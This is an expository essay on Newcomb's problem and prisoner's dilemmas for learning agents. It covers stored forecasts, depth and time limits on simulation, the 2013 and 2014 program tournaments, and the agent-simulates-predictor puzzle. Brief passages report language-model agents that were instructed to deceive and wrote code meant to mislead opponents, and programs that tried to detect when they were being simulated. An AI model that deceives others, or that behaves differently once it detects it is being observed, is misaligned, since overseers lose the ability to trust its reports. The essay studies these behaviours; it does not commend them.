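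Keeping the two-boxing estimate near 10 takes roughly one two-boxing turn that yields 5 for every exploratory trial that yields 15. Two-boxing therefore stays about as rare as the trials, and the share of one-boxing can approach 100 percent as exploration fades. The theorem holds because the policy keeps switching, and the conditions that Bell and colleagues prove for long-run action frequencies allow this outcome. However, a learner that starts with two-boxing gets nothing from its trials of one-boxing, so it continues to two-box.

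In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found this pattern with a stored prediction. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point on the current turn and raises it by a full point on the next. The researchers set the discount factor, the weight on the next turn's reward, to zero so that the agent would consider only the current turn.

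| | Previous action: defect | Previous action: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

An ordinary policy-gradient learner almost always defected, as the derivation predicts. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner with 10 percent exploration cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs and learned to defect in the other two. Krueger and colleagues explain that the Q-learner's current action is usually the same as its last one, so it mostly samples cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection. In the three cooperative runs, its value estimates for the two actions stayed close throughout.

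So an independent or older copy doesn't always lead to two-boxing, since a value-based learner can learn from its own habits that its choices correlate with the predictions. A long lag between the copy and the learner should weaken this effect. A learner that switches to two-boxing then keeps earning high rewards until the records of its earlier one-boxing run out, and when it returns to one-boxing it finds a long series of empty boxes. If the lag is longer than the period over which the learner averages its rewards, one-boxing will look worthless.

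Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, because selection compares whole policies and a learner that has been cooperating with itself scores higher than one that has been defecting against itself. Cooperation also became common when a second policy-gradient method adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over several turns, but not when the method used the reward from only one turn.

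That study treats cooperation as a failure. Krueger and colleagues wanted learners that don't sacrifice present performance to influence their future inputs, as a news recommender would if it changed its readers to make them easier to predict. To prevent this, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited another's previous action. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without selection, though it still reached 20 percent in small populations with replacement at every step. A designer who wants one-boxing should instead keep each policy's records separate. If several different policies share one store, most of the benefit of a policy's one-boxing goes to the others.

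### Valuing later turns

A learner whose objective includes later rewards has a more direct reason to one-box when the forecast is based on its own past actions. If the forecast is the agent's action from k turns ago, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 k turns later. With a discount factor γ, this is worthwhile when γ^k is greater than 0.001. At γ = 0.99, that holds for lags of up to 687 turns.

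Whether the learner detects this delayed effect depends on how it assigns credit. A policy-gradient method that credits each action with all the discounted rewards that follow will include the later $1 million, but a standard Q-learner will not, because it values an action at the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next observation. The next observation here is always the same two boxes, so the second term is equal for both actions and only the $1,000 difference remains. Showing the agent the stored forecast solves this when the lag is one turn, because the forecast is then part of the state and a Q-learner can learn that one-boxing leads to a full box.

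Training in separate episodes removes this reason. If a rollout from one episode sets the forecast in the next, and the learner adds up rewards only within an episode, the later million is never credited to the action that earned it. The same is true if an older checkpoint generates the records in separate runs. The agent's actions then never enter the store and influence later forecasts only by changing the weights that become the next checkpoint. A method that selects among policies over many episodes can still detect the benefit if each policy's forecasts come from its own records.

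### Retraining against a fixed forecast

Another way to use checkpoints is to freeze the forecast, train the policy until it stops improving, and then update the forecast. Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes its environment, calls this repeated retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a performatively optimal policy as the one that gets the most reward once the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is instead one that is best in the environment that results from deploying it, which is the same idea as ratifiability.

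In Newcomb's problem, repeated retraining fails after one round. If the initial policy one-boxes, the opaque box is full, and the best response is to take both boxes. Retraining therefore produces a policy that two-boxes, and the box is then empty. Taking both boxes is still the best response, so further retraining leaves the policy earning $1,000 instead of the original $1,000,000.

Most work in this area has still aimed for stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier algorithms pursue a stable but suboptimal policy because they hold the environment fixed at each step. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) cites two policy-gradient algorithms from 2025 that aim for the optimal policy. Their guarantees depend on conditions such as the policy having a softmax form.

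Mandal's own results are about mixtures, in which the agent draws one policy at random for each episode, such as one it passed through in training. An online algorithm can always produce a mixture that no small change of policy improves, however abruptly the environment responds. But in Mandal's definition, an alternative policy is evaluated in the environments that the existing policies produced, which it can't affect. Always two-boxing therefore beats any mixture by $1,000 times the mixture's average probability of one-boxing, so only a mixture that never one-boxes is stable.

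### Copies that respond

A stored action can't react to what the agent does, but a frozen policy can if it adapts to the other player within an episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) first trained agents to work out what kind of opponent they faced and respond to it, then froze one of them and trained new agents against it. The new agents learned to extort the frozen one, taking a larger share of the reward by exploiting the way it adapted. Cooperation developed only when two extortionate agents played each other and both kept learning, because each one's pressure on the other moved both towards it.

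Repetition alone doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate when they value both past experience and the long term, and otherwise defect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which ordinary learners kept defecting in the repeated game. Learners using LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions will change its opponent's next update, discovered tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and defects only after the other player has.

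Later methods learn this kind of influence instead of calculating it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains an update rule called DUOS against a varied population, with copies of itself as the opponent 40 percent of the time. DUOS makes a naive learner more cooperative and then exploits it, but it reciprocates cooperation from a copy of itself.

An agent facing its own lagged checkpoint could use the same approach, replacing the opponent's next update with its own later forecasts. It would have to account for how an action changes its weights, how those weights change the next checkpoint, and what that checkpoint puts in the box. Standard policy-gradient and Q-learning updates leave out these effects.

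## Simulation with a depth limit or a time limit

A stored rollout shows what the agent did earlier. A designer who wants a fresh simulation can instead stop the regress with a counter. The predictor receives a number k, and each nested simulation receives a number one lower than the level above it. At depth 0, the predictor runs no simulation and returns a default answer.

```
predictor(k):
    if k == 0: return "one box"          # default: the box is full
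    return policy("two boxes on the table", k - 1)

policy(observation, depth):
    forecast = predictor(depth)
    if forecast is "one box": return "both boxes"
    else: return "one box"

environment(k):                          # k is at least 1
    forecast = predictor(k)
    if forecast is "one box": put $1,000,000 in the opaque box
    action = policy("two boxes on the table", k - 1)
    pay out according to action
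```

Every chain of calls now ends after at most k simulations. Theories of program games often assume that programs halt. For example, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) admits only programs that halt against every other program in the game. A counter is a simple way to meet that condition, provided every program passes it on correctly.

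### Odd and even depths

The policy above does the opposite of its forecast. If its simulation shows a full opaque box, it takes both boxes, and if the simulation shows an empty one, it takes only the opaque box. With no limit on depth, this rule has no consistent outcome. With a limit, the predictor always gives an answer, but the answer flips with each added level:

```
predictor(0): full     (default)
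predictor(1): empty    (the copy is told "full" and takes both)
predictor(2): full     (the copy is told "empty" and takes one)
predictor(3): empty
```

The box is full when the depth k is even and empty when it is odd. Increasing k doesn't make the answer converge, since depths 1,000 and 1,001 give different answers, just as depths 2 and 3 do.

The forecast is still correct at every depth above 0, because the real agent receives the same counter as the outermost copy and makes the same choice. The agent earns $1,000,000 when k is even and $1,000 when k is odd. Its simulation is one level shorter than the predictor's, so it is always wrong about what is in the box. An agent that could search one level deeper would know the true contents and make every forecast wrong.

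An agent that one-boxes regardless of the forecast avoids these problems. At any depth k above 0, the predictor runs a copy that takes one box, so it fills the box whatever the default is. Increasing k beyond 1 makes no difference to the result.

More generally, a deterministic policy of this kind is one of four possible functions f from forecasts to actions, and the depth-k forecast is f applied k times to the default forecast.

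| Policy | Default "full" | Default "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | Full | Full |
| Always takes both | Empty | Empty |
| Does what the forecast says | Full | Empty |
| Does the opposite | Full if k is even | Full if k is odd |

The limit is harmless under the first two policies. The third policy returns the default answer unchanged to each higher level of the simulation, just as it would keep repeating the first record in a store of rollouts.

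Some randomness in the policy reduces the effect of the default. Suppose the contrary agent makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, so it one-boxes with probability 0.1 if told "full" and 0.9 if told "empty". If x is the probability that one level returns "full", the next level returns "full" with probability 0.9 − 0.8x. Each level moves the probability to the other side of 0.5 and reduces its distance from 0.5 by a fifth. With a default of "full", the box is full with probability 0.10 at depth 1, 0.55 at depth 10 and 0.46 at depth 11. A designer can compare the forecasts at two consecutive depths. If they differ much, the limit is determining the result.

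The number of policy runs needed for a depth-k forecast depends on how often the policy consults the predictor. With one consultation per decision, the forecast takes k runs. With two, it takes 2ᵏ − 1, which is more than a million at depth 20.

### When agents know that nobody is simulating them

In Newcomb's problem, one level of simulation is enough to reward one-boxing because the environment always fills the box according to the prediction. A player in a prisoner's dilemma is not bound by its prediction, so it can defect even after seeing the opponent cooperate in simulation.

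Kovarik and colleagues use a joint simulation device to show the difficulty. The device obtains both agents' source code, runs one simulated prisoner's dilemma between them and shows the result to the real agents before they choose. The simulated agents have no device of their own, and only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

Agents can't sustain cooperation by each adopting the rule "cooperate if the other agent cooperated in the simulation". An agent that has seen a simulation knows that it is itself real and that nobody will react to its choice, so it does better by defecting, whatever the simulation showed. The simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate either, because their cooperation won't change what the real agents do. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the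 second round counts.

The function-call predictor doesn't have this weakness because the copy and the real agent receive identical inputs. Here, each agent can tell from the screen whether it is the copy or the real agent. A depth counter can also reveal this. If the real agent received k and its outermost copy received k − 1, a policy could take one box at k − 1 and both boxes at k, and receive $1,001,000. The environment above prevents this by giving both the same number.

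### A limited simulation budget

Adding more levels to the joint device doesn't help if the agents know the maximum. Suppose the device, and each simulated device inside it, starts another simulation with probability 0.8, up to three levels deep. The real agents then see zero, one, two or three simulations with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a four-round repeated game with rounds weighted by those probabilities.

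Agents that see three simulations know they are real, so they defect. Agents that see two may be inside a simulation, but the agents watching them will defect anyway, so they defect too. The same argument applies to agents that see one simulation and then to those that see none. If the device always runs all three simulations, the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the game is the same as it would be without the device.

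Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the agents can never be sure they are at the last level and another level always remains likely enough. Uncertainty about the depth isn't enough by itself. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a human overseer who must pull a lever for each further simulation and runs out of patience at some unpredictable point. By their equivalence, this setup corresponds to a repeated game with no known last round. A device that refuses to run with a small fixed probability has the same effect.

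Real computers always have some maximum depth, and the formal argument applies however rarely the device reaches it. If the device continues with probability 0.99 and stops at 1,000 levels, it reaches the cap about once in 23,000 runs. Rational agents should still defect at every level, but the argument for this takes a thousand steps, each relying on the one before. A trained agent that almost never experiences the last level may not learn to defect at every level.

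The result also depends on the game. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium when played once, so agents at the last level can't reward or punish what happened earlier. In a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one, they can choose between the two based on what they saw. Kovarik and colleagues note that limited simulation can therefore still help in some games.

### Exploiting a fixed depth

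The depth limit can also be part of the two programs' own code. In the discussion of a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, the entrant So8res proposed a "rank N MimicBot". At rank 0 it cooperates. At rank n it runs the opponent against a rank n − 1 version of itself and copies what the opponent does. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, whatever their ranks, because the nested simulations eventually reach rank 0, which cooperates, and each level above copies that move. Every rank except 0 defects against a program that always defects.

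An opponent that reads the code can exploit one particular rank. Suppose it cooperates with rank 9 and defects against rank 10. The rank-10 program simulates the opponent playing against rank 9. The simulation outputs cooperation, so the rank-10 program cooperates, and the opponent defects. With the payoffs used earlier (gain $1 or give the other player $3), the opponent gets $4 instead of the $3 from mutual cooperation.

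The same trick fails against rank 11, which simulates the opponent against rank 10, finds that it defects, and defects too. An opponent that defects against rank n therefore gains $1 if it faces rank n and loses $3 if it faces rank n + 1. If the mimic's author draws the rank at random, defecting against rank n is worthwhile only if rank n is more than three times as likely as rank n + 1.

If the author picks a rank from 1 to 100 with equal probability, the opponent does best by cooperating with every rank except 100. The opponent can still exploit the known maximum, but only one time in a hundred. Unlike the agents watching the joint device, the mimic can't revise its choice at each level, so the defection doesn't spread to lower ranks. If there is no maximum and each rank is at least a third as likely as the one below it, the opponent gains nothing by defecting at any rank. A program that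 stops at random, also proposed in the tournament's discussion, can produce such a distribution.

### Timers and what they return

A counter only works if every program uses it. In a game between programs written by different people, the opponent may ignore the counter and start a full simulation of its own. A timer works even against such an opponent. The program runs the opponent for a fixed time, and if the opponent hasn't returned an output by then, the program stops it and returns a default.

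When both programs simulate each other, equal time limits don't produce a forecast. Suppose each gives the other five seconds. The outermost program starts its timer first, so its time runs out first, and it returns its default before any inner simulation has finished. To get a forecast, each level needs a shorter time limit than the one above it. If each program gives its simulation half of the remaining time, starting from ten seconds, about 13 levels fit before the time falls to a millisecond. The number may be 13 or 14 depending on how busy the computer is. For the contrary agent, that difference could decide whether the box is full, so the same experiment might give different results on different days.

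The predictor's default when time runs out can create an incentive to stall. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor stops the copy after ten seconds and fills the opaque box if it has no answer. A policy that waits eleven seconds and then takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 every time. The predictor could leave the opaque box empty instead, much as Lloyd counted a missed deadline as "no". This removes the reward for stalling, but an agent that needs eleven seconds to decide to take only the opaque box gets nothing.

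A better design also gives the real agent a deadline and pays it nothing if it answers late. The copy should get slightly more time than the real agent, so that ordinary variation in running time doesn't cause the copy to time out when the real agent answers on time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a program cooperates when its simulation of the opponent times out, the opponent can exploit it by stalling past the time limit and then defecting. A program that defects after a time-out avoids this, but two such programs with equal time limits will defect against each other even if both would otherwise have cooperated.

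### The 2013 tournament

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (AlexMennen, 2013) reports on a contest that tested some of these ideas. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Every function played each of the others once, and the highest total score won.

The rules were meant to make stalling pointless. A program that failed to answer scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Running out of time was therefore never better than defecting, and making an opponent run out of time earned no more than making it defect.

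There were 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80 percent of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

The four longest programs, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and So8res, ran the opponent in a separate thread so that they could stop it if it took too long. Their scores ranged from 25 to 34. Random opponents were a particular problem for simulators, because a program that cooperates in one simulation may defect in the match. Running the opponent several times can reveal that it is random, but uses more of the ten seconds.

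The ranking was also partly luck. A commenter ran the whole tournament 100 more times and got the results below for some of the entries.

| Entrant | Type of program | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly defects | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulates with a timer | 34 | 36.15 |
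| BloodyShrimp | Simulates with a timer | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Stalls, then usually defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| So8res | Simulates with a timer | 33 | 32.93 |
| nshepperd | Simulates with a timer | 25 | 26.55 |

On average in the reruns, Quinn's program came first, selbram's second and Sy's third. Three other entries were functionally identical and always cooperated. They scored 24, 26 and 28 in the contest, but each averaged about 26.1 in the reruns. The contest's gaps of one or two points at the top are therefore weak evidence of which program was better.

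Rerunning the matches removes the luck of the random draws, but not the effect of which programs entered. Selbram's program was designed to cooperate with other mimics and to defect against programs that didn't simulate properly. Selbram expected many more mimics than entered, and in the contest the program defected every time. It did well because the field contained many simple programs that cooperated without checking what it would do. With more mimics, the ranking might have been very different.

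A contest of this size can still show that a technique works or expose a specific failure. Nshepperd's program, for example, crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that also used Scheme's command for running code. The contest can't show that random choice is generally better than simulation, or which programs would survive if entrants could revise their code after seeing the results. Several commenters pointed out that a program that detected random opponents and defected against them would have done well.

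### Stalling and detecting simulation

After the results came out, a commenter proposed "Hawkbot", which would wait 9.999 seconds and then defect. Any opponent that simulated it without a timer would run out of time. Others replied that a sensible simulator would have a timer, and that Hawkbot could get at most one point, the same as for mutual defection, from an opponent that failed to answer.

Quinn had already entered a milder version. It cooperated with programs that always cooperated and waited nine seconds before defecting against all others. An opponent could run it once within the ten-second limit, but not twice. HonoreDB's program, written to simulate its opponent twice, ran out of time against it. Quinn explained that the delay was meant to make opponents lose a point, since they would probably have defected anyway.

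So the delay didn't raise Quinn's own score, and the program's first place in the reruns isn't evidence that stalling does. The delay only lowered a rival's score, which matters when there is a single prize for first place. Training agents on their rank in a population would create the same incentive to lower rivals' scores, even if the payoffs were chosen as carefully as AlexMennen's.

Entrants also tried to make their programs detect whether they were being simulated. Quinn's program checked the clock after its delay, in case an opponent had removed the delay before running it. Quinn hoped to fool such opponents, but no opponent did this.

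BloodyShrimp's program checked whether the length of the opponent's code changed. An author who picks a mimic's rank at random might include the code for picking it in the submitted version but not in the versions used in simulations. BloodyShrimp's program could then cooperate with the shorter version and defect against the submitted one. In practice, the check mostly caught programs that ran simple tests on their opponents.

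Running an opponent's code can also put the simulator at risk. One entrant noticed that, in the contest's setup, a simulated program might be able to overwrite basic commands in the simulator and perhaps force the simulator to cooperate. A predictor that simulates an agent able to write code should therefore run the copy in an isolated environment.

### A repeated game with a known end

In 2014 tetronian2 organised a follow-up in which programs could run each other but not read each other's code. The game was now a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds, with a smaller penalty for running out of time. Many of the eleven programs simulated what their opponent would do in later rounds.

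Simulation did much better in this tournament. Over 1,000 runs, the two programs that tied for first place both simulated their opponent to check whether it would punish defection. One limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents could simulate it without running out of time. An agent that benefits when others know it will cooperate has a reason to answer quickly, the opposite of Quinn's reason for delay.

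Knowing which round was last didn't prevent cooperation either. In this game mutual cooperation earned each program 3 points a round and mutual defection earned 1, while defecting against a cooperator earned 5. Suppose a program cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. In round 98 it also simulates its opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, and it defects at once if either would be a defection. An opponent that plans to defect in either of those rounds loses the benefit of cooperation from round 98 on. An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points in that round but loses 4 over the next two. The best response is therefore to cooperate to the end, and two such programs do this when they play each other.

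Agents watching a joint simulation can't make this work because each can defect once it knows it is real. A submitted program can't change its plan in the last round, so its opponent can learn the plan in advance and respond to it.

### Language models that write the programs

The entrants in 2013 found it hard to write a program that analyses another program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave this job to language models. They first tested whether models could read the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

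A predictor that reads an agent's code without running it isn't slowed by delays in the program. But its forecast can be wrong even for a short deterministic program, which a simulation would predict exactly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. In each run the model wrote a first program and revised it nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's program, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses.

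The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The model still wrote most revisions in response to the opponent's last program, but it analysed that program while writing, so the new program no longer had to analyse its opponent during play. This avoids mutual simulation in much the same way as a stored rollout does, and in both cases the information is one version out of date.

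One deceptive agent wrote a simulation with a depth of one for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's. Its program simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the move with the best resulting score. The program assumed a greedy reply instead of running the opponent's code. This assumption served as the default answer, so the search always ended, but the forecast could be wrong if the opponent planned further ahead.

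Another approach is to replace programs with strategies written in plain language. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a contest from November 2025, entrants published such strategies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them. One participant suggested in a reply that programs could examine or run each other instead. Another answered that this had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse its opponents is too complex for them to analyse. The language-model results suggest that this is too pessimistic for short programs, at least when a model does the analysis.

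Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments between classic strategies and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They varied the probability that a match would end after each round, which changed how predictable its end was. The models were highly competitive and consistently survived the tournaments' rounds of selection. They chose moves directly and didn't simulate each other, so the experiment doesn't test a depth-limited predictor. A direct test would give models a simulation tool and compare how they play with a known maximum depth and with an uncertain one.

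## An agent with enough computing power to simulate its predictor

Depth and time limits are meant for programs that could each run the other. If the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, no regress occurs. The agent can run the predictor to the end, but the predictor can't run the agent and has to reason about the agent's code instead.

In Newcomb's problem, being able to simulate the predictor can cost the agent almost a million dollars. This puzzle is called "agent simulates predictor". The earliest post on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is from 2011, by the user cousin_it, and later posts credit the idea to Gary Drescher.

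### How the agent loses $999,000

```
predictor():
    study the policy's code for up to 1,000 steps
    if this shows that the policy takes one box: return "one box"
    else: return "both boxes"
```

policy(observation):
    forecast = predictor()               # runs to the end
    if forecast is "one box": box = 1000000
    else: box = 0
    if box + 1000 > box: return "both boxes"
    else: return "one box"
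```

The policy runs the predictor to find out how much is in the opaque box, then treats that amount as fixed. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the policy takes both. The predictor can work out that the policy always takes both in a few steps of reasoning, without running it, because box + 1000 is greater than box whatever the box contains. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

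The predictor's forecast is correct, and so is the agent's simulation of it. But the agent holds the forecast fixed when it compares its actions, and the forecast depends on the agent comparing them that way. A weaker agent, which knows only that the predictor is usually right, could compare whole policies, take one box and get $1,000,000.

Treating its choice as evidence about the forecast doesn't help the agent either. That reasoning normally favors one-boxing, but an agent that has already calculated the forecast learns nothing more about it by choosing.

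The forum user orthonormal gives a formal version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent can search for longer, but the predictor has stronger axioms. The agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. When orthonormal swaps the two proof systems, the agent takes only the opaque box, which is full.

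The same thing can happen between two players. An answer to Chris_Leong's question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* describes a game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate people and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1.

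### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

One reply is that the agent should choose its policy first and compute the forecast afterwards. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this policy selection. The agent compares complete mappings from observations to actions, picks the best one, and then looks up the action that mapping assigns to what it has observed.

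Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a blackmailer who can predict the agent. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release pays because that costs less, but an agent that selects a policy refuses, so the blackmailer never releases the virus. They point out that a policy-selecting agent can always choose the policy of responding to each observation as it comes, whereas an agent that decides only after observing can't always act like a policy selector.

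In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, however, the agent calculates the forecast instead of seeing it. If it uses its full computing power to compare policies, it may calculate the forecast along the way, and then it faces the same problem as before. So the agent also has to choose its policy early.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, makes this precise with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent can run its inductor for n steps, but it chooses a policy after only f(n) steps, where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. The policy can then use everything the agent works out later. The predictor has g(n) steps, fewer than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can repeat the calculation that selected the policy and respond to the result.

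Suppose n is a million and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm, so the agent chooses after about 20 steps. A predictor with 1,000 steps can repeat those 20, but not the full million. The best policy at that point is to one-box predictably. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure the agent will one-box, the agent can do slightly better by two-boxing just under 5 percent of the time, which adds about $50 to its average payoff.

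But an agent that has thought for 20 steps knows very little, and the guarantee covers only what happens as n grows. The agent has to choose late enough to have sensible beliefs and early enough not to know the forecast. abramdemski offers no principle for setting f and calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". With a slower-growing f, the agent can handle more predictors but takes longer to find good policies. Richard_Ngo suggested choosing in several stages, with each stage deciding how to use the next. Martín Soto replied that this helps in particular cases but doesn't remove the trade-off, since nobody can say in general which information an agent should ignore.

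In another of abramdemski's examples, a creator reads an agent's code and runs it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that reasons from the fact that it exists can conclude that the creator has already approved it, and skip the flowers. The creator would foresee this and never run it. Policy selection solves the problem only if the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, and a single piece of sensory data may be enough for that inference.

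### Declining to run the predictor

A simpler agent returns "one box" without running the predictor. Even a very weak predictor can follow that code to the end, so it fills the box.

Running the predictor and ignoring its answer may also work, depending on how the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor reasons about the agent's code, it can work out that the answer has no effect. But if it runs the agent under a time limit, it will run out of time during the agent's call to the predictor. If it then leaves the box empty by default, the agent misses out on the million despite taking one box. It is safer for the agent to return its action before starting any long computation.

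Refusing to simulate helps an agent only if its opponent can foresee the refusal. In the number game, an agent that always writes 5 gets $5 against an opponent who understands this and also writes 5. It gets nothing against an opponent who writes 9 anyway, while an agent that simulates would get $1. If every opponent writes 9 against a simulator, refusing to simulate is better on average only when more than one in five opponents would respond by writing 5.

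The agent could also use its extra power to defy the predictor, by simulating it and doing the opposite of what it forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches learning theory for AI alignment, gives this as a reason why a much weaker predictor can't be reliable. In Newcomb's problem, though, defiance leaves the agent with nothing. The predictor above can't show that a defiant policy takes one box, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then takes only that box.

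### Whether the problem is fair

Some people reject the problem as unfair instead of solving it. Chris_Leong starts from the idea that no algorithm can do well on every problem, because a problem can be designed to punish a particular kind of agent. On one common definition, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions, not on how it reaches them. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor is always right, but agent simulates predictor seems unfair, because a weak predictor may misjudge an agent whose code is too complicated, even if that agent one-boxes.

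One respondent in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* agrees and adds that the problem fits none of three formal classes of fair problems they had worked out. Another answer describes a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from the earlier ones. In that series, an agent that keeps one-boxing will eventually find the box full, whatever its code, so the payoff does depend on its policy.

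Kosoy raised a related objection in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Her example is a "predictor" with one line of code, which always defects, and a code comment that reads "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." No agent should cooperate with that program in the hope of changing its forecast. Abram Demski agreed that some predictors are so weak that an agent should ignore them.

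This is a good objection when the problem is underspecified. Whether one-boxing is worthwhile depends on whether changing the policy would change the forecast, and calling the predictor "weak" doesn't settle that. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes a similar point about the formal version, where the agent's axioms can't establish that the predictor's are consistent, so two-boxing is arguably right. Once a designer has written the predictor, though, the question can be answered. For example, a predictor that gives up on complicated agents in effect limits how complicated an agent can be, and an agent can learn to stay within that limit even if it is unfair.

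### Learning to run no expensive programs

Kosoy's own proposal, in the same discussion, is an agent that learns this from experience. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that knows its source code and sees its complete internal state at the start of each round. The predictor simulates the agent's move for that round and then makes the same move. The prediction is correct as long as the agent doesn't run any program that takes too much computation for the predictor to run. If the agent does, the prediction may be wrong, and Kosoy suggests defection as the default.

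With the standard payoffs (gain $1 yourself or give the other player $3), the agent gets the following in each round:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no expensive program | $3 | $1 |
| Runs an expensive program | $0 | $1 |

The agent can learn the rule "if I run no expensive programs and cooperate, the predictor will cooperate". This rule is an incomplete hypothesis, meaning that it describes only part of the environment. Kosoy's agents learn to earn at least as much as any true incomplete hypothesis guarantees, provided they consider that hypothesis from the start. This one guarantees $3 a round, so the agent settles on cooperation.

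The agent might also learn exactly how its internal state determines the forecast, which amounts to simulating the predictor. Kosoy argues that this wouldn't change its behavior. The agent still wouldn't know what its own state will be, so the knowledge guarantees it only the payoff for mutual defection.

The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- The agent plays many rounds and cares enough about later ones to spend time learning.
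- The predictor can see any random numbers the agent uses, and the agent's ordinary processing is cheap enough for the predictor to run.
- The agent can't exploit the predictor. If the default were cooperation, running an expensive program and defecting would pay $4.
- The agent considers from the start that running a program might affect its rewards in ways other than through the program's output.

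The last assumption is the least usual, because most theories of decision-making assume that thinking uses no resources and can't be observed. An agent built on such a theory could play forever without considering that its own computation was causing the problem. Kosoy accepts that allowing for side effects of computation makes learning harder, and would prefer an agent that expects few of them. Kosoy also assumes that no program keeps running from one round into the next, but doubts that this assumption matters.

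Demski described how an agent might learn the same lesson without meeting the predictor repeatedly. The agent spends the first part of its thinking time practicing on smaller, randomly chosen problems in which two programs exchange source code and then play a game. From these it can learn that deciding early often leads to better results, because a weaker program can follow the early part of the agent's reasoning. If the agent learns this too late in its deliberation, its best remaining choice is probably to take both boxes.

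### Agents that discount the future steeply

Demski's main objection concerns a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. If the agent meets the predictor rarely and discounts the future steeply, the extra $1,000 now outweighs the million at the next meeting, so the agent takes both boxes every time. Yet at every meeting it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably one-boxes. It would also be willing to commit to one-boxing next time.

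Kosoy replied that such an agent should take both boxes, because it values the present far more than the future and one-boxing would do worse by that standard. If the agent can make a commitment that the predictor can see, it should take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing at the next meeting. Kosoy also considers steep discounting a poor test of learning agents, because an agent that hardly values the future has no time to learn.

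Demski answered that the predictor might have the agent's source code and think about it before the first meeting. A one-boxing agent would then find the box full the first time, so steep discounting couldn't justify two-boxing. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time, since it has to learn this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn.

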